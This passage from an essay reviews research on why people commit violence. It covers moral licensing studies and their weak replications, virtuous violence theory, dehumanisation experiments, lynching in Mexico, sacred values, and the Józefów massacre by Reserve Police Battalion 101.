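| When there should be no licensing | The act is plainly wrong and of the same kind as the good deed, so he would look like a hypocrite | The act is too plainly wrong to reinterpret, or has nothing to do with the good deed |

### The star applicant and the police chief

The best-known experiments are in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001). In one, Princeton students chose one of five applicants for a starting job at a large consulting firm. Each applicant had a photograph, a name, a college, a subject and an average grade. The fourth was clearly the best, with an economics degree from a prestigious college and the highest grades. For some students this applicant was a black man or a white woman, and for others a white man. The other four applicants were always white men. More than 83 per cent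 of the 132 students chose the fourth applicant.

After three unrelated questions, the student reads that he is the police chief of a small rural town whose population has always been white. He has overheard officers he considers excellent telling racist jokes. A black patrolman joined a couple of years ago and quit within a year, complaining of hostile working conditions. The chief regrets all this, but the force is effective and he doesn't want unrest. He now has to recruit an officer, and the student is asked whether the job is better suited to one ethnicity. In the version about sex, students read about a cement company that needs someone to bargain with foremen on building sites, and say whether the job suits a man or a woman.

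Students rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that race or sex made no difference and higher scores favoured the white or male candidate. Those who had earlier been able to choose a black man or a woman averaged 4.8, and the others averaged 4.4. Monin and Miller point out that the earlier choice had proved very little, because turning down the best applicant would have been self-defeating.

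A wish to be even-handed doesn't seem to explain why students who had given the first job to a black man gave the second to a white man. If it did, those who had first chosen a white man should have leaned towards a black officer or a woman, and they didn't. It is harder to tell whether the answers were prejudiced, since a student might have wanted to spare a black recruit the treatment the last one received. Monin and Miller accept that credentials help well-meaning people say what they think as well as helping bigots get away with prejudice. They also think credentials only reduce the fear of looking prejudiced, and don't make anyone keener to discriminate. If they are right, the sergeant's Saturdays could at most remove a restraint on hitting the boy, not make him want to do it.

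In another of their experiments, students judged five statements about women, such as that they need a man to protect them. Some students read statements about "most" women, and others read the same statements about "some" women. Those who read "most" rejected about four of the five statements, while the others rejected about two and a half, so those who read "most" had more chance to show that they weren't sexist. The men among them were then more willing than men who had read "some" to say that the cement job suited a man (5.1 against 4.4), but the women were not.

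### How the effect shrank

In 2015, Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg pooled 91 experiments with 7,397 participants and estimated the moral licensing effect at *d* = 0.31, which is small to medium. They also found that published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones, a sign of publication bias. Researchers who find no effect are less likely to get their results into a journal, so an average of the published results is too high.

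*Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrects for this bias in two ways. The first method assumes that small studies exaggerate the effect most, and estimates what a study large enough to rule out chance would find. It gave an effect size of −0.05, which is close to zero. The second method estimates how much more likely journals are to publish statistically significant results and adjusts the average accordingly, which gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspect that the first estimate may be too low and the second too high.

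Attempts to repeat the original experiments have been just as damaging to the case for moral licensing. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin reported that people who wrote a story about themselves using words such as "caring" and "generous" then gave less to charity. Their groups had only 14 to 17 people each. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) tested 105 and 150 Dutch students and 940 Americans, and found no licensing in any of the three studies. When they pooled these results with the original ones, the effect size (*d*) was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. About half of the participants had not followed the instructions, either writing about someone else or denying that they had the traits, but the result was the same among those who had.

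Monin and Miller's own findings have replicated little better. Ferguson and colleagues report that a group of laboratories repeated the experiment with the statements about women and got *d* = 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the star applicant on 932 Americans, following a plan fixed in advance. The effect was close to zero for the police question (0.02 to 0.08). For the cement question it was moderate but in the opposite direction to the original (−0.50 to −0.38), so people who had been able to hire a woman were less inclined to say that the next job suited a man.

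Attitudes may have changed since 2001. In comments published with Chambers (2024), *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, the reviewer Štěpán Bahník suggests that students then may have felt they were choosing the star despite the star's race or sex, while people now may feel they are choosing the star because of it. Choosing someone for being black or female may be weaker proof of fairness. In the new study, more people chose the star when the star was black or female than when he was a white man, which fits this explanation. But this explanation can't account for why so many other licensing results have failed to replicate.

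In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues repeated randomly chosen licensing studies online, with samples two and a half times as large. Of the 25 findings they tested, 73 per cent had originally shown licensing, but only 8 per cent did so when repeated. Another 72 per cent showed no effect, and 20 per cent showed the opposite, with people behaving better after a good deed.

### Doing wrong and failing to do good

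Psychologists call that opposite pattern moral consistency, and they knew about it long before licensing. In one older study, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood afterward. Salesmen use the same effect when they ask for something small before asking for more. Ferguson and colleagues included such studies in their meta-analysis of 217 effects and 31,242 people because an earlier good deed might lead to either licensing or consistency.

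The pooled data showed licensing when the second act was something bad, such as cheating (*g* = 0.25), but not when it was a failure to do something good, such as give to charity (−0.07). This is hard to explain under either theory, because people usually judge a failure to help less harshly than an active wrong, so licensing should be more common for failures to help. The pattern is more worrying where violence is concerned, since hitting someone is an active wrong. But the 0.25 is a plain average, and unpublished results made up only about a quarter of the data.

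Another finding seems to count against the credentials explanation. Licensing appeared when the two acts were of different kinds (0.17) but not when they were of the same kind (−0.06), although credentials should work only when the acts are of the same kind. Studies in which people first agree to a small favour may explain this, since both requests usually concern the same sort of help and people who agree to the first tend to agree to the second.

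### Whether anybody is watching

The most useful recent analysis asks about the audience. If a good deed eases a person's conscience, it should do so whether or not anyone sees what he does next, because he takes his conscience with him into an empty room. If it protects his reputation, it should matter mainly when other people are watching. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and, where they could, coded whether anyone could see the participants' answers:

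| Who could see the answers | Effects | People | *g* before correcting for publication bias | *g* after correcting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Unclear, or others in the room who weren't watching | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| The experimenter, or someone else the participants knew about | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

After the correction, only people who knew that someone was watching showed any licensing. Rotella and colleagues suggest that it takes more to earn a good reputation than to keep one. Someone who has just shown an observer that he is generous can then be a little mean and still seem decent, but a stranger who does the same can't. They think so many replications failed because researchers have moved their experiments online, where nobody is watching the participants.

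The evidence for this explanation is thinner than the size of the meta-analysis suggests. The 0.51 comes from 11 effects, with an average of about 50 people each, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.00 to 0.79. Nobody chose at random which studies would have participants watched, so the two kinds of study may differ in other ways. Sachdeva's participants and the Dutch students who failed to show the effect all filled in paper questionnaires in a laboratory, so online research can't fully explain the difference either. Very small groups explain it better.

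Monin and Miller also had evidence for the self-image explanation. They had promised participants in the first two experiments that their answers were anonymous. In a third, after the student had chosen the star applicant, a second experimenter knocked on the door and handed over the police question as if it belonged to a separate study. He apparently knew nothing of the earlier choice, so it could not improve his opinion of the student. These students still leaned towards a white officer about as much as those with one experimenter (4.8 against 4.9), and more than those with no credentials (4.2). But only 30 people took part, about ten in each group. Of the two later studies that Ferguson and colleagues cite on this point, one found licensing only when both acts were public, and the other only when the second was private.

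Rotella and colleagues call the evidence on self-image inconclusive and suggest that people may license themselves in private if prompted to think about how good they are. That is reasonable, but nearly all the support for an effect on people who are alone is gone, and what remains looks more like people managing their reputations than soothing their consciences.

### How far this reaches violence

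None of these experiments gave people a chance to hurt anybody. Rotella and colleagues sorted the behaviour they pooled into cooperation, the environment and discrimination. The outcomes in Donnelly and colleagues' sample include hiring a less qualified candidate, reporting less taxable income, giving less to charity, buying a luxury instead of a necessity and, closest to violence, identifying a white suspect less often.

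Researchers could easily test whether good deeds license aggression by asking half the participants to help someone, then letting everyone choose the strength of a fake electric shock, a measure Bandura used in his work on moral disengagement. No such experiment appears to have been published. The closest evidence is a study by Szu-Han Lin, Jingjing Ma and Russell Johnson (2016), who tracked managers over consecutive days and found that those who behaved more ethically than usual on one day tended to be more abusive towards their staff on the next. Abuse here means things like ridicule and shouting, not physical violence. The researchers attributed the link partly to moral credit and partly to fatigue from behaving well. Because they observed the managers without assigning anyone to behave well, something else about those days may have caused both the ethical behaviour and the abuse.

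There is better reason to think that good deeds affect how *other* people judge harm. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* describes research in which people condemned a hit-and-run driver less if he had previously helped the homeless, and in which staff tolerated more abuse from a boss who had previously behaved morally. So a person who expects his good reputation to make others judge him less harshly may be right. This could matter after an assault, when neighbours or colleagues decide whether to believe the victim.

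If licensing does work through reputation, it should have little effect on most violence. A husband who beats his wife in private has no onlookers who might excuse him because of his charity work, at least while he is hitting her. In a bar there are onlookers, but most of them don't know about the man's good deeds. Rotella and colleagues don't expect large effects, and say that nobody steals a car because he gave to charity. The sergeant is a more plausible case, since his colleagues know about the boxing club and he can dispute why he threw the punch, but this is still a guess.

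### Past suffering as a licence

Monin and Miller suggested that people may also gain credentials from what others have done to them, since few people would blame a victim of medical malpractice for thinking badly of doctors. Groups have suffered too, often for centuries, and a nation that remembers being a victim might find it easier to harm others.

Michael Wohl and Nyla Branscombe (2008) tested a version of moral licensing in four experiments. They measured collective guilt, the guilt people feel for what their group has done even if they took no part.

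| Participants | What the researchers reminded them of | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jewish Canadians | The Holocaust, or nothing | Less guilt over harm to Palestinians after the reminder |
| Jewish and non-Jewish people | The Holocaust, or the Cambodian genocide | Less guilt after the Holocaust reminder, but only among Jewish people |
| Americans, in two experiments | The attacks of 11 September 2001 or on Pearl Harbor, or the suffering of an unrelated group | Less guilt over harm in Iraq after a reminder of an attack on Americans |

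The comparison with Cambodia shows that people have to think about their own group's suffering, not just any genocide. The American results show that the pattern isn't limited to Jews or to the conflict with the Palestinians. Pearl Harbor is especially informative because a Japanese attack in 1941 gives nobody a reason to fear Iraqis.

"Licence" is probably the wrong word, though. The victims of the Holocaust had not done a good deed that their descendants could draw on. In the first experiment, participants reminded of the Holocaust were also more inclined to see Palestinian terrorism as the cause of the conflict, and this accounted for at least part of the drop in guilt. People using up moral credit would admit that their side had done wrong and feel entitled to it, but these participants seem to have concluded that their side was defending itself. That is closer to moral credentials, which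 make an act look different, and closer still to motivated reasoning about the enemy. Some participants may not have been biased at all, because a person who has just been thinking about the murder of his grandparents may sincerely judge present threats to be more serious.

Feeling less guilt also does not mean that someone will do harm. The participants lived in North America and were judging what other people had done, in most cases thousands of miles away. Less guilt might make them less willing to object to a war or to support compensation for its victims, but the experiments did not measure whether they would support or join an attack.

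How people remember harm may matter more than whether they remember it. *The Shadows of the Past* (2017) distinguishes the belief that one's group is a perpetual victim from the fear that it may become a victimiser. In a study of the Northern Ireland conflict, people with a stronger sense of perpetual victimhood were less willing to forgive and reconcile, while those with a stronger fear of becoming victimisers were more willing. In an experiment, people who saw their group as a perpetual victim remembered harm less accurately only when the victims were Palestinians. Those who feared becoming victimisers remembered harm more accurately, whoever the victims were.

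Remembered suffering can even lead a group to help other groups that are suffering now, according to a chapter in *The Social Psychology of Good and Evil* (2016), edited by Arthur Miller. Whether it does depends on whether the group's members think their history gives them rights or obligations. Two grandchildren of a survivor can hear the same stories, and one may conclude that his people must never be weak again, while the other concludes that nobody should ever do this to anyone.

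## Violence that people believe is morally right

A person who concludes that his people must never be weak again may come to see an attack as a duty, and then he doesn't need to rely on an excuse or a good reputation. The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai (2014) think most violence is like this. In *Why are people violent?*, the opening chapter of their book *Virtuous Violence*, they argue that people who beat, torture or kill usually feel, at the moment they do it, that the victim ought to suffer or die. The book's title describes how attackers see themselves, but Fiske and Rai say they consider most violence immoral.

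### Violence to put a relationship right

On their account, people hurt others to make a relationship what they think it ought to be. It may be the attacker's relationship with the victim or with someone else, such as the friends whose respect he would lose by letting an insult pass. Fiske had earlier argued that people everywhere build their relationships from four basic types, and each type can seem to call for violence:

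| Type of relationship | What people owe each other | A violent example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communal sharing | To stand together as one | Brothers kill their sister because they think her affair has disgraced the whole family |
| Authority ranking | Obedience from below, protection from above | A father beats his son for answering back |
| Equality matching | Like for like | A clan that has lost a man to its neighbours kills one of theirs |
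| Market pricing | A return in proportion to what is at stake | A general bombs a city, killing 1,000 civilians, because he expects to save 10,000 by shortening the war |

Fiske and Rai think people use violence at every stage of a relationship. A gang may beat a new member to make him one of them, and a man may kill the wife who is leaving him. In the Philippines, Ilongot headhunters told the anthropologist Renato Rosaldo that grief for their own dead drove them to kill.

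The type affects what would satisfy the attacker. If the man in the bar thinks the stranger owes him something for the shove, an apology or a fresh drink might satisfy him. But if he thinks the stranger was trying to belittle him in front of everyone, a free drink could make things worse.

In Bandura's theory, people are restrained by the guilt they expect to feel, unless they find an excuse. Fiske and Rai describe men who would feel guilty or ashamed if they *didn't* hit someone. The two theories have opposite implications for preventing violence. If Bandura is right, getting an attacker to think about right and wrong should restrain him, but if Fiske and Rai are right, he is attacking because he is already thinking about right and wrong.

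Their theory is about motives, which can come from feeling without any reasoning. But an attacker of this kind has to believe that somebody has broken the terms of a relationship, that his victim did it, and that only suffering will put it right. He can reach each of these beliefs through good or bad reasoning.

### Is the moral motive real?

Fiske and Rai's evidence comes mainly from wide reading in history, anthropology and psychology. Some people use force simply to get what they want, and in *The dénouement* (2014), the book's closing chapter, Fiske and Rai concede that nobody can work out from the available data what share of violence, or even of homicide, has a moral motive. They argue that their theory can be useful without that figure, just as Newton's laws were useful although he never showed what proportion of the world's motion they explained.

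The comparison with Newton's laws does little to support the theory. Astronomers can use those laws to calculate where a planet will be next month, so nobody needed a count to see that they worked. But "most violence is morally motivated" is a claim about a proportion, and without a count it is only an informed impression. It is also hard to think of a quarrel that would count against the theory, because nearly all quarrels involve some relationship, and nearly everyone who has hit somebody can say what the other person did to deserve it, just as the Roman commander Piso found a reason for condemning each of his three men.

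*How Moral Beliefs Influence Collective Violence. Evidence From Lynching in Mexico* (Nussio, 2023) gives three other explanations for why violent people talk about morality. Attackers may invent the moral reason afterwards. Their circumstances, such as living where the police don't come, may produce both their morals and their violence. Or committing violence may change what they think is right. Interviews with attackers can't rule out any of these explanations.

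Attackers' actions are better evidence of their motives than their words. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) point out that killers often humiliate their victims first, hold show trials, or tell the victims that they deserve it. Someone who saw his victim as a mere obstacle would have no reason to do this. An excuse made up later can't explain this behaviour, though a sadist might do some of it for pleasure.

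### Breaking a stranger's thumb

An old theory holds that dehumanising victims removes people's usual reluctance to hurt them. Rai and colleagues think this is true only of instrumental violence, such as hurting someone for money. Someone who wants to punish needs a victim who planned the wrong, can feel the pain, and will understand why it is happening. So Rai and colleagues tested the prediction that dehumanisation makes people more willing to harm for gain, but not more willing to harm someone they think deserves it.

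In the first study, people rated how far various victims could plan, feel pain, love and hate. Those who thought sweatshop workers and laboratory animals had less of a mental life approved more of sweatshops and animal experiments (*r* = 0.39). People's views of the mental lives of murderers and enemy soldiers were unrelated to their approval of executions or of killing in war (*r* = 0.01). But these groups of victims differ in many ways, and anyone who sincerely believes that mice feel little pain has good reason to worry less about experiments on them. All 101 people in a second study therefore answered questions about American drone strikes. Those who saw the victims as less human approved more of the strikes when the victims were Iraqi civilians killed by accident (*r* = 0.34), but not when they were terrorists.

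In the main experiment, 363 people imagined they could break a stranger's thumb without anyone finding out. Some would get $2 million for it. Others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half of each group read that the stranger was John, 29, with brown hair, who was "ambitious and imaginative, but also high-strung and insecure". The other half read only that he was a man. The table shows their average willingness to break his thumb, with higher numbers meaning more willing.

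| Reason for breaking the thumb | He is just "a man" | He is John |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| He recruits women into prostitution | 4.04 | 4.13 |

The description mattered when people were acting for money (a *d* of about 0.33), but not when they were punishing the stranger. However, the theory requires the description to matter *more* for money than for punishment, and the evidence for that is weaker. If there were no real difference between the two cases, chance would produce a gap this large about nine times in a hundred. Leaving out the description may also have had an effect other than dehumanising the stranger. It is easier to hurt somebody you know nothing about, and people can read "a man" without believing that he lacks feelings.

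Two further experiments reversed the order. People who imagined hurting a stranger for money then rated him as having less of a mind than people who had not imagined hurting him did (3.91 against 4.46). Those who imagined hurting him for his immoral behaviour did not rate him lower. When the stranger started out seeming barely human, people who imagined punishing him saw him as more human. This suggests that people look for an excuse when they harm someone for gain, as Bandura would expect, but don't need one when they think the harm is deserved.

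Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated one of the paper's results with 855 people, compared with 182 originally, and it held up. This is some evidence for the result, since only 14 of the 26 studies they repeated held up. But they repeated only results that were originally statistically significant, and the more surprising half of the theory rests on finding no difference, so the successful replication supports that half less.

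Other evidence, however, links moral condemnation to dehumanisation. In the three studies of *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, people who felt more anger, disgust or contempt towards an offender also dehumanised him more, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.37. *‘It’s not just immoral!’* reports that people rated wrongdoers as less "evolved" the more harm they did to others. The prison execution teams that Bandura and his colleagues studied also dehumanised the condemned, even though execution is clearly a punishment.

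Much of this disagreement is about what to count as dehumanisation. Rai and colleagues count only the denial that someone can think and feel. In their view, calling a man a rat may be a way of degrading someone you know is human and will mind. This distinction is reasonable, and it would explain why people use animal names for enemies they also torture. But the names may matter more to a researcher who wants to predict violence. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* combines a meta-analysis, studies in several cultures and an experiment, and argues that openly describing people as less than human does increase support for violence between groups.

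### Lynching in Mexico City

In 2004 a crowd in San Juan Ixtayopan, on the southern edge of Mexico City, seized and attacked three men it took for kidnappers, two of whom died. Television stations broadcast the attack live, and most of the country called it barbaric. Cruz (2026), in *The politics of contemporary lynching in Mexico*, argues that calling such a crowd irrational misses the political side of its actions in places where people live with insecurity and inequality. The crowd had a reason that many parents would share, but the men were undercover federal police officers.

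Most Mexican lynchings are less extreme. Typically a crowd beats a thief, and about 14 per cent of the cases in Nussio's collection of newspaper reports ended in a death. Nobody pays the crowd, and its members usually belong to the same ethnic group and social class as the victim, so neither greed nor racism explains much. That makes lynching a good case for studying the influence of moral beliefs.

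In February 2022, Nussio's interviewers told 2,183 adults in 340 neighbourhoods a story about a thief who robs a woman in the street at knifepoint. A passer-by takes the knife from him, and then a large number of people gather, insult him and "punish" him. About 71 per cent of respondents agreed with the crowd, 45 per cent said they would join in, and nearly 10 per cent said they had already taken part in something similar.

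Half of the participants, chosen at random, first spent five to ten minutes answering 38 questions about morality. The interviewers asked, for example, whether it is important to treat people equally, respect authority and be loyal to one's group, and whether killing is always wrong. They never hinted at an answer. The other half got the same questions after the story, so the questions could not affect what they said about the thief.

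People who had answered the moral questions first were less supportive of lynching on every measure. Their average willingness to take part was 2.15 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.42 for the others, and they were more inclined to call the police and to want the attackers sentenced. When interviewers asked what they felt about the thief, 20.6 per cent mentioned something like pity or compassion, compared with 13.7 per cent of the others.

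Nussio argues that the moral questions did not simply make people want to look good to the interviewer. Equally many people in both groups admitted to having taken part in a lynching, which someone trying to look good would probably hide. A bigger problem is that the 38 questions included several about violence itself, such as whether killing is always wrong and whether it is all right to torture suspected terrorists. Thinking about violence, rather than about morality in general, may therefore have made people more reluctant, and Nussio could not test the questions separately. The participants were also sitting calmly at home, so their answers may not reflect how they would react right after seeing a woman robbed.

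Nussio also measured which moral values people held. He scored each person by how much they cared about loyalty, authority and purity, which he calls group-oriented values, minus how much they cared about avoiding harm and being fair. Scores ranged from −2.9 to +1.9. For each extra point, willingness to join a lynching was 0.27 points higher on the four-point scale, even among people in the same neighbourhood with similar education, wealth and trust in the government. People with higher scores also felt less compassion for the thief, though they were no angrier with him. They were somewhat more likely to have taken part in a lynching, but in the analysis with the most thorough controls this could have been due to chance. Surprisingly, they were also more in favour of calling the police on the crowd, presumably because the score included respect for authority.

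This second result is only a correlation, and Nussio did not try to change people's values, which he thinks are fairly stable. Another of his papers, *The “Dark Side” of Community Ties*, gives a simpler explanation of why people in close-knit communities join in. Lynch mobs have no organisation, so they depend on solidarity and peer pressure among neighbours. A man who values loyalty may beat a thief because his neighbours are doing it and he would be ashamed to stand aside. Fiske and Rai would call that a moral motive too, though it has little to do with what the thief deserves.

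Thinking about morality made people less willing to join a lynching, while caring about some parts of morality went with being more willing. The two results are compatible if nearly everyone believes that hurting people is wrong but doesn't have that belief in mind when thinking about a thief, and moral questions remind them of it. The questions reduced support even among people with strongly group-oriented values, which Fiske and Rai's view doesn't easily explain. If most people who would join a lynching are acting on their morals, asking about those morals should have made at least some of them more willing.

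### How people in Michoacán argue for harsh punishment

Anger seems to play a large part in support for harsh punishment in western Mexico, where drug gangs and vigilantes both operate. For *Anger and support for retribution in Mexico's drug war*, García-Ponce, Young and Zeitzoff (2021) surveyed 1,200 people there and found that those affected by violence were angrier and more in favour of harsh punishment, including by vigilantes.

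Baron, García-Ponce and colleagues (2025) studied how people justify violent punishment in *Moral reasoning and support for punitive violence after crime*. They held 62 long interviews with people affected by violence in the Mexican state of Michoacán and sorted the reasons they gave for the punishments they preferred. People constantly appealed to what is right or just, but about as often to oppose violent punishment as to support it. Those arguing for violence more often weighed benefits against drawbacks or described criminals as less than human.

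The evidence here supports neither Kohlberg's hope that people who reason from principle will turn against violence nor the fear that talk of justice drives people to it. The arguments that tended to favour violence were practical. Someone might say, for example, that the police will let a kidnapper go by Friday, that he will kidnap again, and that a beating at least keeps him off the street for a while. This may be a fair calculation where the courts don't work, and working courts could answer this kind of reasoning. The finding about dehumanising talk is harder to reconcile with Rai and colleagues, since these people wanted to see criminals punished.

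The interviews can't show whether people's reasons produced their preferences. Someone who wants a kidnapper dead out of fury may find the practical argument easier to defend to a researcher. Elsewhere, people seem to care less about whether violence works. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* found that young Israeli Jews who supported violence in their country's conflicts did so more from a sense of justice than because they thought it would be useful.

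### Sacred values and offers of money

Some people will not weigh costs and benefits on certain questions. Psychologists call a value sacred when its holder refuses to trade it for money or other material goods. Sacred values need not be religious; a nation can be one. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* notes that people are readier to use violence for sacred values than for ordinary ones, and that they reason about sacred values in terms of duty. *What Sustains Wars* quotes Ramadan Shallah, then leader of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, who told interviewers in 2009 that he would never accept the existence of Israel and that resistance was a sacred duty.

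If violence came from calculation, a better offer should reduce it. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki (2007) tested this with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each person read about a possible peace deal that required their side to give up something important, such as land or the refugees' right to return. One version included only this deal, a second added a large material benefit for their side, and a third added a painful symbolic concession by the other side.

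Among people who held the issue sacred, adding a material benefit to the deal increased anger at it and support for violence against it, even though the new deal included everything in the original. Adding a symbolic concession with no monetary value reduced both. The angry reaction makes sense if the money turns a sacrifice into a sale, as it would for a man who was reluctantly giving up his grandfather's land for peace and was then offered cash for it.

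People who hold sacred values are therefore still reasoning, but from the premise that some things cannot be bought. They can respond to evidence that the other side respects that premise, which is more encouraging than the usual picture of a fanatic. However, the deals were hypothetical, and someone who indignantly rejects a bribe in an interview may accept a real one.

Brain researchers have looked for signs that people stop weighing costs and consequences when a cause is sacred to them. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona lay in a scanner and said how willing they were to fight and die for various causes. When the cause was sacred, they showed less activity in regions at the front and side of the brain that earlier studies had linked to working out costs and consequences. One of these regions became active when they saw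 that their peers had answered differently, at least in those who were open to influence, which suggests that they could reconsider. But any quick, easy answer might also need less activity, whether or not it involves morality. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* warns that the findings may not hold for others because researchers chose these participants for being extreme.

### Protest violence in the scanner

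Strong moral opinions are much more common than sacred values, and they also seem to make violence more acceptable. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) defines a moral conviction as a belief that a person ties to their basic sense of right and wrong and takes to be true for everyone. It cites an analysis of 18 million tweets from the 2015 Baltimore protests against police brutality, in which the number of arrests in an hour rose with the number of moralising tweets in the hours before.

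A moral conviction could increase support for violence in at least two ways. It might weaken a person's restraint, or it might make the violence itself seem valuable. Workman, Yoder and Decety (2020), in *The Dark Side of Morality*, tried to tell these apart by scanning the brains of Chicago-area volunteers. The 32 they analysed were all liberals. Participants saw photographs of real violent protests, each presented with a cause, such as abortion rights, that the protesters supposedly supported or opposed, and rated how appropriate the violence was. The researchers had hidden the banners and matched photographs with causes at random, so any difference came from the cause.

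The more appropriate people thought violence for their own side was, the more activity they showed in two brain regions that respond to rewards, the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex. Stronger conviction on an issue also went with more activity in the ventral striatum, but the researchers found no link between conviction and the region they associate with self-control. Decety says in the University of Chicago's account of the study that the brain responded almost as if the violence were "a 'valuable' thing".

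The scans can't establish that. Participants saw no *peaceful* protests for causes they supported, so the reward regions may have been responding to the cause rather than the violence. Those regions also respond to many things besides reward, so activity there is weak evidence of what anyone is thinking. Participants with stronger overall convictions about their own side's causes did not rate their side's violence as clearly more appropriate (*r* = 0.12). In a commentary published with the study, Andrea Lavazza called its conclusions an over-interpretation.

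The evidence on self-control has also changed. In Decety and colleagues' 2025 review of the same experiment, people with stronger overall conviction showed *less* activity in the self-control region when looking at violence for their own side. We would expect this if conviction weakens self-control, an explanation the original paper rejected. The study suggests that people react differently to violence for a cause they believe in, but a questionnaire could have shown that for less money.

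### Villains and a folk hero

In *The role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism*, Bélanger, Snook and colleagues (2026) report six studies with American Democrats, Republicans, Muslims, environmentalists and supporters of Black Lives Matter. They compared people whose devotion to a cause had taken over their lives with people whose devotion fitted in with the rest of their lives. The first group tended to identify with villains and the second with heroes, and those who identified with villains were more supportive of political violence. This is odd given virtuous violence theory, which leads us to expect that violent people see themselves as the good side.

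The researchers also changed these identities in experiments. When they put 315 environmentalists into an obsessive frame of mind, the environmentalists identified more with villains and endorsed more violence. Support for violence also rose when 179 Black Lives Matter supporters adopted the role of a villain. But the last study, with 236 environmentalists, suggests that these people had not given up on morality, since they saw villains as justified and harmless and heroes as harmful. All six studies measured what people endorsed, not what they did, and playing a villain for a few minutes may only make people feel free to say outrageous things.

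On 4 December 2024 a gunman shot dead Brian Thompson, the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, and Americans argued over whether the killer was a hero. Police arrested Luigi Mangione five days later. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai were running a survey at the time, inviting a new random batch of people every other day, so they could compare those who answered before and after each event. To measure support for violence, they had people read an invented news story about a man who attacks a political opponent with a baseball bat after an argument, then say how far they supported him, whether he was probably provoked, and whether he should face charges (Dolan 2026, *The "folk hero" narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats' support for violence*).

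Support for violence hardly changed across the whole sample. Democrats became slightly less supportive of violence against Republicans after the shooting, but more supportive after the arrest, when people online began to celebrate Mangione as a man fighting a corrupt industry. Vargiu and Nai conclude in *Partisan Differences in Support for Political Violence* that public discourse shaped these attitudes. The timing fits, and an arrest by itself seems unlikely to make violence more appealing. But they didn't know which participants had seen the celebrations, and they had barely a week of answers after the arrest because the survey ended on 17 December. Support may instead have risen because the shock of the killing wore off.

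If their explanation is right, many people borrowed a moral argument and applied it to a target it didn't fit, since Thompson was not a politician and the story about the baseball bat had nothing to do with insurance. People also seem more tolerant of violence when they have a particular wrongdoer in mind. The political science site Good Authority describes research by Clifford and colleagues, who asked Americans about aggressive and violent acts against the person they thought was doing the most harm to the country. Only about 30 per cent rejected all the acts, and some of those who accepted one had rejected violence between the parties when asked about it in general.

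General opinion has changed much less. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) reports that most Americans still reject political violence, though many of them may have in mind an exception they would consider just.

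## What groups believe when they take part in mass violence

People who tell a pollster that a killing would be just seldom have to carry it out, but campaigns of mass killing need thousands of people to do the killing. Scholars disagree about what moves them. The killers may believe that their victims have to die, or they may think little about the victims and kill because an officer told them to, because their friends are doing it, because they are afraid, or because they want the victims' cattle. Better arguments might have stopped some of the killers if they acted on beliefs about the victims, but would have made little difference if they acted from fear or conformity.

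### The offer at Józefów

The best-documented case is Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 Hamburg men drafted into the police because they were too old for the front. Their average age was 39. Most had been dockers, lorry drivers, warehousemen and the like, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. In *One Day in Jozefow*, Browning (1991) reconstructed what they did from interrogations of 210 former members, mostly in the 1960s.

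On 13 July 1942 the men drove to Józefów, a Polish village with about 1,800 Jewish inhabitants. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had tears in his eyes as he told them to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot all the other Jews. He said he didn't like the order, but that remembering the bombs falling on women and children in Germany might help them carry it out. Two witnesses recalled him adding that the Jews of the village had supported the partisans. Then he said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out.

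One man stepped forward. When his captain began to berate him, Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and another ten or twelve men stepped forward. They handed in their rifles and waited for other work. The day before, a lieutenant who owned a timber business had said that he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children, and Trapp's staff had assigned him to escort the labourers.

The other men rounded up the villagers. In the forest, each member of a firing squad paired off with one victim, walked him or her into the trees, and fired into the neck from behind. Some men stopped after they had started shooting. One asked to stop after his second victim turned out to be a German, a mother from Kassel with her daughter. Another deliberately missed in the fourth round, ran into the woods and vomited. Officers excused most of those who said they couldn't go on. By dusk the battalion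 had killed about 1,500 people. Browning later estimated that between 10 and 20 per cent of the men refused to shoot or found a way out of it.

Nobody was punished severely for refusing. One man got extra guard duty and no promotion, while the lieutenant went home to Hamburg that autumn and was promoted. So the men at Józefów were not killing to save their own lives, although most of them told interrogators that they had had no choice. When they learned that others remembered Trapp's offer, they said they hadn't heard it. A few were franker, including one who said he had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward and another who said that he *had* been a coward. One said he did not begin to think he had done wrong until years later.

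The men who refused gave reasons that were just as practical. One had his own workshop at home and didn't care about a career in the police. The lieutenant said the same about his business, and he was the only one to mention Jews, saying he had known many through his work.

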